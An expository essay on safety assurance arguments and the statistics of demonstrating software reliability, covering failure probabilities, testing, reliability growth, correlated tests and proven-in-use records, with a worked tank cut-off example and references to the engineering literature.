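# Assurance arguments for systems that cannot be decomposed into specified parts

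## What an assurance argument is and what it needs from a system's parts

An assurance argument is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system has some stated property. The property is usually safety, and a safety case is the document that sets out the argument for one use of the system in one environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own in the late 1980s. Regulators in these industries stopped prescribing methods and instead set goals, leaving operators to argue that their plant met them. The practice has critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that there is no robust evidence of how well it works as a form of regulation.

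Suppose a factory fills a tank with solvent, and a cut-off system has to close the inlet valve whenever the liquid passes a mark. The claim is that the cut-off fails on fewer than one in a thousand of those occasions. The evidence is the manufacturer's records for the sensors and the valve, plus a test report on the control program. The reasoning connects the evidence to the claim. The sensors detect the level, the program sends a command, and the valve closes. Nothing else has to happen, so the cut-off can fail only if one of these steps fails. With the argument laid out this way, a critic can point to a specific flaw, such as records that come from tanks of water rather than solvent, or reasoning that leaves out the power supply.

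The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for claims to be explicit in this way, with the assumptions about the environment written down and preferably a number attached. Many industries instead certify systems against a standard, which leaves the reasoning implicit. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* warns that a weakness peculiar to one system can then go unnoticed, because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard.

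### Putting a number on failure

Engineers mostly use two measures of reliability. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. It suits equipment that acts only when needed, such as the cut-off or a reactor's emergency shutdown. For systems that control something continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers use the failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

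Newcomers often object that software cannot have a failure probability at all. A program does not wear out. Given the same input in the same state it does the same thing every time, and engineers accordingly call its failures "systematic", in contrast to the random failures of hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, reply that the word describes how a fault produces a failure and tells us nothing about when failures will turn up. Write F for the set of inputs on which the program goes wrong (counting its internal state and the timing as part of the input), and Q(x) for the probability that the next demand is the input x. Then

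pfd = the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

F stays the same until somebody changes the program. But nobody can predict which x comes next, and nobody knows F, since anyone who did would repair the fault. Suppose the cut-off program mishandles a reading that arrives just as its clock resets, and that one demand in 5,000 arrives at such a moment. The program fails on that input every time, so its pfd is 0.0002.

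Q is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real use. If the factory moves the cut-off to a plant where one demand in 50 coincides with a clock reset, the pfd becomes 0.02 even though the code is unchanged. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a particular use of a system. Deciding whether a given x belongs to F requires an oracle, which is whatever determines whether a test output is right or wrong. A person with a stopwatch can do this for the tank, but the outputs of other systems are much harder to judge.

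A claim sets a bound on the pfd, say below 0.001, while confidence is the probability that the claim is true. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on twenty years of debate and name this distinction as the thing they would stress most if they were starting again. Doubts about the test equipment, the oracle or the assumptions lower the confidence even when the bound stays the same. If an assessor has 99% confidence in the claim and knows nothing about the remaining 1%, the worst case for that 1% is a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, which is about 0.011, or eleven times the claimed bound.

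### Arguing from the parts to the whole

Engineers could support the claim by filling the tank thousands of times, but they usually prefer to argue by decomposition. They give each part a specification, a statement of what it must do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. For example, a sensor must signal within one second of the liquid reaching it, and the valve must close within two seconds of a command. They verify each part against its specification, either by testing it or from records of the same part in service elsewhere. They then model how the parts combine and use the model to calculate the reliability of the whole. The model is often a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure of the whole back to the failures of parts that could cause it.

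Suppose the tank has two cheap sensors, either of which can trigger the cut-off, and each misses one high level in fifty. If they fail independently, the probability that both miss is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Suppose also that the valve fails with probability 0.0003 and the electronics with probability 0.0001. The cut-off fails if both sensors miss, the valve fails or the electronics fail, and because these probabilities are so small, the total is very nearly their sum, 0.0008. The maximum under the claim is 0.001, so we can calculate before anyone fills a tank that the program's failure probability must be no more than about 0.0002.

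Aircraft makers do the same calculation for real aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, describes a catastrophe that requires two faults at once. If the first fault is present but undetected no more than a thousandth of the time, and the second occurs at a rate of one per million flight hours, the combination meets a requirement of one per billion flight hours.

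The method requires the right specification for every part. A typical safety analysis, as the FAA describes it, includes a list of the parts with their performance specifications or design standards. Verifying a part requires access to it and an oracle to judge whether its output is correct. Service records help only if the earlier use resembled the new one. The National Research Council's committee gives the example of guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. On Ariane 5, the assumptions about the software's surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

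The argument is most fragile in its model of how the parts combine. Suppose one in twenty of a sensor's failures comes from sludge that disables both sensors at once. Sludge alone then makes the pair fail with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which uses up the allowance for the entire cut-off. Even correct components can form a faulty system, and software adds interactions that no designer planned. One module can overwrite another's variables, for example, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a manageable model has trouble representing such interactions.

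The program's own figure of 0.0002 also has to be justified. A few tests can establish a lot about a physical part because its behaviour is continuous, so a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. But a program that handles a reading of ten correctly may still fail on nine. Tables of component lifetimes don't help either, because a program fails through faults in its design, not through wear.

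### How much reliability industries ask for

A budget of 0.0002 is undemanding by aviation standards. The FAA wants any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, to have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one occurrence in about 114,000 years of flight. As a rule, no single failure may cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is.

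The number originated with Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system causes together. They later assumed that an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and divided the rate equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The requirement was therefore itself derived by decomposition, and it relies on a round-number guess at how many causes there are.

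A required failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this rate still leaves about one chance in ten of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They call requirements at this level "ultra-high", and these lie far beyond what testing can establish before a system enters service.

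Software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency faces a milder requirement, roughly one failure in every thousand to ten thousand times it is needed. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) that 10⁻⁴ is the best probability of failure on demand (pfd) anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It wants its conservative figures to carry 95 to 99% confidence. A plant that needs a lower probability has to combine separate systems, and for the most important functions the regulator expects one of them to work without a computer. Figures for a plant's protection as a whole can therefore be far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) gave 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B, a British reactor, and 10⁻⁹ for the proposed UK EPR.

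### Aviation's decision to leave software out of the sum

DO-178B is a guidance document for airborne software from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* dates it to December 1992 and its revision, DO-178C, to December 2011. DO-178B sets no numerical reliability requirement for software, and Littlewood and Strigini quote the reasoning from its 1985 predecessor and a 1992 draft. The drafters had examined techniques for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification, and concluded that none of the available methods gave figures trustworthy enough to serve as requirements.

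DO-178B has a list of objectives instead of a number: document the requirements, trace each one to the code, and show how much of the code the tests exercise. The FAA calls this kind of work development assurance and still accepts it for systems too complex to test exhaustively. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* lists the number of objectives at each level alongside the failure probability for that level.

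| Level | Associated probability | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 28 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |

Rushby asks what connects the two columns. Software at the 10⁻⁹ level has to meet one more objective and stricter independence rules than software at the 10⁻⁷ level, and it is hard to see why that should make a hundredfold difference.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected to the aviation position, which they paraphrased as saying that a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove that a product achieves it, and so certifiers will use "some other, insufficient method". Some readers called this a caricature, as the two later acknowledged, but the underlying objection is harder to dismiss. If 10⁻⁹ comes out of a risk analysis of the whole aircraft, it has to cover failures from every cause, including design faults. Leaving the software out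 is like entering zero for the cut-off program because its paperwork was in order. The total still looks fine, but it no longer supports the claim about the tank. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the software's surroundings so that nobody needs ultra-high reliability from it, which is broadly what the nuclear regulators do.

Defenders of DO-178B argue that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ statistically, its drafters were right not to ask for it. Other engineers oppose assigning any probability to design faults because they think it invites self-delusion. The FAA restricts its numbers to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and points out that the safety aircraft have achieved in service under this regime continues to be acceptable. That service record is real evidence and probably the best aviation has, but it accumulates only after aircraft have flown for years,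 and a regulator has to decide beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also think it is useful to learn when the grounds for confidence before deployment are thin.

### Software and networks without specified parts

DO-178B depends on a written statement of what the software has to do. If the factory instead buys a controller whose maker will not release the design, it has no specification for the modules inside and cannot verify them one by one. Records of earlier use may not fill this gap. Littlewood and Strigini found that companies seldom document such records well enough for confident prediction, and the records come from different operational profiles.

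Security evaluators have the same problem. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) draws on work in a laboratory that tests IT products under the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme. When a vendor includes a bundled third-party library in the evaluation, it must produce design evidence for a component it does not control, and the evaluation stalls. In some products, the random numbers come from licensed silicon that the vendor is unable to document and the supplier refuses to document.

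In these cases the missing documents may at least exist in somebody else's files. Suppose, though, that the level sensors are replaced with a camera and a neural network trained to judge from the picture whether the tank is too full. Engineers choose the network's general layout and the example pictures. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers fit the examples. The requirement on the whole network is clear enough, but nobody wrote requirements for its parts, so there is no list to check one by one. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes requirements on deep networks as "notoriously difficult to check", and notes that developers train some neural components without any requirements, which leaves validation to outside checks. General-purpose AI models also lack a settled operational profile when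 they are built because, as Habli and colleagues observe, their developers do not explicitly consider the final system that will contain them.

This is not true of every network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents a design whose inputs take a limited set of discrete values, with a formal ground truth that gives the right answer for each. Verification checks every allowed input and corrects every discrepancy, leaving no errors. That works because the inputs are few enough to enumerate and the ground truth is perfect. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, too many to enumerate. Whether researchers can recover describable parts from a large network after training is a separate, open question.

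Failure can still be defined for the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini argue for defining it by the system's effect on its user, because so many programs have vague or unwritten requirements. A writer whose article vanishes knows that the word processor has failed, whatever its specification says, and an overflowing tank is just as clearly a failure. A pfd is therefore still meaningful for a system with no specified parts, and the most direct evidence for it comes from running the whole system and counting the failures.

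## What testing a system as a whole can show

Suppose the factory's engineers fill the tank many times, choosing the conditions of each filling at random, with the same frequencies as in ordinary production, and the cut-off works every time. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a bad system would be to produce the same result. If the pfd is p and the demands are independent of one another, the system passes one demand with probability 1 − p and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a pfd of 0.001 passes a thousand demands with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a thousand clean fillings are weak evidence that the pfd is below 0.001.

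Engineers who want 99% confidence have to bring that chance down to 1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which requires n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

So they need 4,603 fillings without a failure. An assessor who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' theorem, needs one fewer. After n fillings without a failure, that assessor's probability that the pfd exceeds 0.001 is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹, which drops below 1% at n = 4,602. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) rounds the requirement to 4,600.

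Although the numbers nearly coincide, "confidence" has a different meaning in the two calculations. In the classical one, it means that software worse than the bound would have only a small chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). That describes the test procedure, not the probability that the claim is true. The Bayesian calculation does give that probability, but the result depends on the prior the assessor supplies.

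The formula implies that 99% confidence takes about 4.6/p clean demands and 95% takes about 3/p. Going from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more tests, while lowering the pfd bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. For 99% confidence, the cut-off's control program, with its allowance of 0.0002, needs about 23,000 clean demands. A bound of 10⁻⁴ needs 46,000, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor. If one filling in the series fails and the engineers leave the system as it is, they need about 6,600 fillings in all before they can again claim 0.001 with 99% confidence.

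### Hours instead of demands

For a system that runs continuously, the failure rate λ takes the place of the pfd, and the chance of getting through t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after such a run. They gave every value of λ the same weight beforehand. Bayes' theorem then turns t₀ clean hours into the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates more strongly the longer the test has lasted. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that density gives

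P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards.

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. It has a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000 hours, and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million. Predicting a median life of a billion hours from testing alone requires a billion hours of failure-free running.

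Littlewood and Strigini concede that their prior is "rather unrealistic", because giving equal weight to every possible failure rate puts nearly all the weight on absurdly high ones. They chose it because a more common way of expressing ignorance breaks down when a test produces no failures: the resulting probabilities add up to infinity and cannot be used for prediction. There is therefore little reason to rely on the exact form of t₀/(t₀ + t). But the classical method gives a result within an order of magnitude of it unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs, and by that method 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours takes about 46,000 hours of testing without failure. Feasible tests fall several orders of magnitude short of a billion hours, and small changes to the prior do not make up the difference.

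### Many copies, and systems that can run faster than life

Manufacturers can shorten the wait for a failure by testing many copies of a system at once. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much this helps. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers run n copies, replace any that fails, and stop at the r-th failure, the expected length of the test is 10¹⁰ × r/n hours. The expected wait for the first failure is therefore 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli doubt that makers of such expensive systems could often afford to test more than ten.

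Stopping at one failure also makes the test unreliable. If engineers set it up to reject a good system only 5% of the time, it has a more than 50% chance of accepting a system that fails ten times too often. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to about 1%, but the test is then expected to take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

All of this assumes that tests run in real time, but they need not, because hours of testing matter only through the number of inputs tested. Let K be the number of inputs the system handles per hour in use, and R the time needed to test one input. A ten-hour mission contains 10K inputs, so to keep the mission's failure probability at 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure on each input can be at most about 10⁻⁹/(10K). The expected test time before a failure is R divided by that probability, or R × 10K × 10⁹. Butler and Finelli held R at a tenth of a second and varied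 K.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testing is practical for some systems like those in the bottom rows. A reactor's shutdown software, for example, may wait a year for a demand that a simulator can reproduce in moments. But testers can't choose K to suit the test. Flying requires a flight control system to handle ten or more inputs a second. Slower systems also tend to do more computing per input, so R usually grows as K shrinks, and Butler and Finelli expect the two changes to roughly cancel out. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli accept that testing could show ultra-high reliability for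 a very slow system with a very fast test, but they treat such systems as outside their subject.

### Learning from debugging

Most new programs fail at least once in thousands of demands. Programmers repair each fault and resume testing, and the gaps between failures tend to lengthen. A reliability growth model is a formula fitted to these gaps to estimate how reliable the program is now and how it will improve. It lets engineers use the hours spent debugging as evidence, instead of only the hours since the last repair. Littlewood warns that no single model works for every program, but engineers can compare each model's earlier predictions with how the same program then behaved, and keep the models that prove accurate. This often works well for modest reliability targets.

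Testing has diminishing returns when the target is demanding. Littlewood and Strigini give the record of a command and control system, which includes these four entries.

| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood says every data set his research centre has analysed shows the same pattern.

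The explanation is that faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. A fault that causes a failure every week will probably be found and fixed before one that causes a failure every century. Later faults are therefore harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Edward Adams documented an extreme case at IBM in 1984, in data on nine large software products that Littlewood reprints. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how often each would cause a failure. A fault in the most frequent class caused a failure about once in 19 months of running. Roughly a third of all the faults were in the rarest class, where each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years.

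Adams's percentages and rates together imply that, for the first product on his list, the most frequent 2% of faults would cause about two thirds of all failures, and the rarest third would cause less than 1%. Early debugging therefore greatly improves reliability. But if a thousand faults remain that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years, the program still fails about once every five years, and removing any one of them lowers the failure rate by a tenth of a per cent. Adams's data also suggest that some large systems eventually stop improving, because a repair has become as likely to do harm as good.

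Butler and Finelli tried to work out how long debugging would take to reach the aviation target. They used a 1982 experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, which recorded the failure probability of six programs as programmers removed one fault after another. Program A1 failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, with each repair cutting the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. For a system with ten inputs a second, the target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, and the extrapolated line falls below that after 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs the figure ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

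The figure of 340,000 years is an extrapolation. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to six points covering three orders of magnitude and extended it over another eleven, assuming for the sake of argument that the fit stayed perfect. Their conclusion would hold with a different line, because a fault that appears once in 10¹⁴ inputs takes about 10¹⁴ inputs to find by running the program. They repeated the calculation for an easier case, in which the system receives one input a minute and the test bench runs a thousand times faster than real time. Program A1 would then have 17 faults to remove, and the last would take 42 years.

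### Why a repair can cancel the evidence before it

Most growth models assume that every repair works, or they average the bad repairs in with the good, which is a weakness even when the target is modest. A repair changes the program and can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that the potential damage from a bad repair has no upper limit. The failures recorded before the repair contain no information about the new code.

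Suppose the cut-off passes 4,000 fillings and fails on the next, and a programmer corrects the faulty line. The 4,000 successes can't be credited to the corrected program, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. If past projects showed that one repair in fifty introduces a serious fault, the new version would have a 2% chance of containing one. That alone would rule out 99% confidence until the new version had run long enough to remove the doubt. Littlewood's conservative rule is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last repair, so the engineers would need another 4,603 fillings.

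Littlewood considers doubt about the last repair the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, and more serious for nuclear systems than diminishing returns. Testing to a target of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ takes a long time but may be feasible, while the doubt about the last repair remains whatever the target.

### What the count takes for granted

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ depends on assumptions that somebody has to defend in each case:

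- The test inputs follow the operational profile.
- The oracle catches every failure.
- The test rig behaves like the real installation.
- The demands are independent, and p is the same for each of them.
- The software and the hardware under it stay as they were during the test.

Ordinary testing is not designed to meet the requirement on inputs. Testers deliberately pick awkward cases, such as readings at the edge of the permitted range, because faults gather there. This helps them find faults, but the results are a poor basis for estimating a pfd. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, reserves the name "statistical testing" for tests that a random process generates with the probabilities of real use, and only this kind supports reliability estimates directly. Leaving out even a rare condition of real use can make the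 estimate too low. If the factory's power dips during one filling in 200 and the test rig has a steady supply, the pfd could be as high as 0.005 however many test fillings succeed.

An imperfect oracle causes a similar problem. If it overlooks half of all failures at random, running twice as many tests will compensate. But if it checks that the valve closed and not that it stayed closed, it will miss every failure in which the valve reopens, however many tests are run.

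Engineers still dispute whether software meets the condition of independent demands with a constant p. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that it usually does not, because programs have memory and their surroundings change. One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter on every run and fails when the counter overflows. It succeeds 65,535 times and is then certain to fail on the next run. By the usual formula, those successes would have supported a pfd below about 0.00007 with 99% confidence. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across copies, because running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance that any of them will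 last for two hours.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook sampling mistake. They argue that if behaviour depends on the date, the test has to sample the dates on which people will use the system. They think the model fits reactor protection well, because demands may come a year apart, so the outcome of one should not affect the next, and engineers can argue that p stays roughly constant for a while. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model might fit a simple interlock with no memory.

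The reply is mathematically correct. Testers can often fix the problem with the counter too, by making each test a full run from one restart to the next, so that the overflow happens inside a test. But the black-box test then depends on some knowledge of the system's internals, because testers have to know about the counter, just as they have to suspect that dates matter before they sample them. An engineer with the design documents can look up the counter, but someone assessing a bought-in controller without documents has to guess.

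### When successes come in clusters

Failures also tend to cluster. An aircraft that meets one pocket of turbulence will probably meet another, and a program whose memory one failure has corrupted may fail again on the next input. Salako and Zhao describe this with one extra number, the probability that a failure immediately follows another failure. If this number equals the pfd, p, the demands are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. At the extreme, where it equals 1, a system that passes its first demand passes all the others, so its probability of passing n tests is 1 − p, whatever n is. With a pfd slightly worse than 10⁻⁴, such a system has a chance of just under 0.9999 of passing a million tests.

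Nobody needs to think this likely for it to cause trouble. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and considers three possibilities before testing:

- a good system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and independent demands (75%);
- a bad system with a pfd of 10⁻³ and independent demands (20%);
- a system slightly worse than 10⁻⁴ whose test results are perfectly correlated (5%).

After 10,000 clean tests, the bad independent system is almost ruled out, and confidence in the claim has risen from 75% to 93%. Confidence then falls to 85% after 100,000 clean tests and to 0.07% after a million. By then even the good system would probably have failed, since it fails once in 100,000 demands on average, whereas the correlated system would easily have passed.

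Salako and Zhao prove that the same thing happens in general. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. With a 5% doubt about positive correlation, this confidence at first stays close to the figure for independent tests, then rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), 100,000 failure-free tests support a pfd below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence if the tests are independent. A prior doubt of 0.35% about positive correlation weakens the 99% bound to 0.1, which is about two thousand times worse.

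If the software might contain no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, because a fault-free program also passes any number of tests. An assessor who starts 70% sure that there are no faults, with a 5% doubt about correlation, ends up about 93% sure of the bound and stays there. A few failures can also prevent the collapse. A system with perfectly correlated results cannot fail some tests and pass others, so a failure followed by a long run of passes rules out perfect correlation, although the assessor then needs many more successes.

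These are worst cases, and real demands are unlikely to be perfectly correlated. But perfect correlation describes a broken test quite well. If the test generator never produces the inputs that cause trouble, or the oracle never detects the failures, then one success guarantees the next, and a million successes provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao name both faults as possible reasons for a suspiciously clean record. More tests of the same kind cannot rule them out, so the assessor needs evidence about the test itself. The assessor could start by running a deliberately broken copy of the program to check that the oracle reports the failures.

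### Faster computers

Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that faster computers had made the number of tests less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, because cheap machines can emulate a system and test it very extensively. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports that a test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core when testing a control algorithm already in service. Showing a pfd of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure, which a single core could run in four hours at that speed. For small programs of this type, it is now practical to run enough tests to support a bound far stricter than the usual nuclear targets.

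Most of those four hours would be spent running the oracle, an executable version of the formal specification. Without it, the rig could run about a million cases per second per core. The rig could have an oracle only because a formal specification existed. Real-time software gains much less because, according to Ashmore, the equivalent demonstration for a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 4.6 million hours.

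Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 2011 that once tests are plentiful, other doubts limit confidence, above all doubt about whether the oracle and the test harness (the equipment and software that run the tests) deserve complete trust. For the assessor with 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand was about 0.011. If the missing 1% is doubt about the oracle and the harness, a thousand times more tests may tighten the bound on the pfd to 10⁻⁶, but the worst-case chance of failure falls only to 0.010. Nearly all of the extra testing is wasted, and the assessor would have done better to spend the money on checking the oracle.

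The 1993 paper calculates how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given reliability claim at a given confidence, and leaves readers to judge whether they can afford it. Other writers often credit it with a fixed ceiling on what anyone can demonstrate, usually a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but its authors deny having proposed one and call the idea of a single limit for all systems absurd. In 2022 they still held that nobody can demonstrate ultra-high reliability before a system enters service, and they expected this to remain true. They also pointed to the Sizewell B software, for which testing eventually demonstrated the required pfd of 10⁻³ with high confidence. The limit falls somewhere between those two levels, depending on the system, which may be a protection program of a few lines or an air traffic control network spread over many computers,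 and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it.

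## What a record of past operation can show

A product that has been in service for years has usually met far more demands than its next buyer could feasibly test. Suppose the factory wants a ready-made controller for the flow into its tank. The maker will not release the design, but it can show that 5,000 of these controllers have run for ten years without a dangerous failure. Engineers call an argument from such a record "proven in use". The record replaces the specification and development documents that the buyer cannot see, and for software of unknown origin it may be the only evidence available. Daniels and Tudor describe pressure from industry to allow ready-made and open-source software in safety-critical systems, including aircraft, based on its service history.

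### The hours a standard asks for

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Annex D of its Part 7 gives guidance on judging existing software by its operating record. It applies the formula for failure-free testing to hours already run, so supporting a claimed failure rate of λ again requires about 3/λ failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6/λ for 99%. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calculates the hours for each level.

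| Level | Failures per hour must be below | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |

Annex D's own table is stricter. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, which for level 4 runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Ladkin's hours are enough to show that the rate is below the top of the range. Annex D, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, aims at the bottom and so asks for ten times as many hours, or 3 × 10⁹ for level 4 at 95% confidence. (One entry for level 1 breaks the pattern and looks like a misprint, since it asks for fewer hours at 99% confidence than at 95%.)

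The 5,000 controllers have run for a combined 438 million hours or so. By Ladkin's table, that is enough for level 4 at 95% confidence but just short of it at 99%. It is about a seventh of the hours that Annex D calls for.

### Plugging in the numbers

Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers would like to do no more than add up the hours of operation, look up the corresponding level and declare the software good for it. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, accept the arithmetic but argue that this approach generally won't work, because the conditions the arithmetic depends on seldom hold for real software and its service history.

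One condition is that the software must receive the same distribution of inputs in its new job as in its old one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a "similar" distribution is not enough, and give the example of a debug or maintenance mode. Some critical software has a special combination of inputs that lets a maintainer look at its internal data. While in this mode, the software routinely fails to do its normal job. The buyer may not know the combination, and the maker leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant. If the buyer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even if the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

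The definition of the pfd shows how much harm a small mismatch can do. Suppose a share ε of the new inputs never occurred in the old service, and every other input is at most c times as common as it was before. Then

new pfd ≤ c × old pfd + ε.

If one new input in 10,000 triggers maintenance mode, the new pfd can be 0.0001 even if the old one was zero. The formula also suggests that "identical" is slightly stricter than necessary, because a small mismatch weakens the claim without invalidating it. But the buyer has to know ε and c to use the formula, and a buyer without documents doesn't know which differences between inputs matter.

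The method is harder to apply to operating systems. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, well above the figure for level 3. Because an operating system has memory, each trial has to be a full run from start-up to shutdown, and everything the system receives during that run, including the timing, counts as a single input. Hardly any such input occurs twice, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Even a restart may not clear the memory completely, because the Linux kernel deliberately preserves part of it to help generate random numbers. Ladkin concludes that the method looks "close to infeasible" for operating systems, although Annex D singles them out as particularly suitable for it.

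The client could reply, probably correctly, that most of these sequences differ in ways that do not affect the result. But showing this requires knowledge of how the system works inside, and the operating record was appealing because it made such knowledge unnecessary. Software that returns to a fixed initial state after every demand, as some reactor protection systems do, largely avoids the problem.

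A record can also depend on conditions that nobody thought to write down. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer had tried to rule out any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of logs from places with good reception would not have revealed the dependence.

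The people who kept the record must also have noticed every failure. Some failures do no harm at the time. For instance, a faulty sensor may briefly report a high temperature, and the software may fail to open a relief valve that was not actually needed. A log of dangerous events will not include this software failure. A failure may also go unnoticed because another fault masks it or because an operator steps in and closes a valve by hand. As with an imperfect test oracle, more hours of operation can make up for failures that users miss at random, but not for a kind of failure that they never recognise. Daniels and Tudor point out that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight control software did exactly what its requirements specified. A log that counted only departures from the requirements would have recorded no software failure in either crash.

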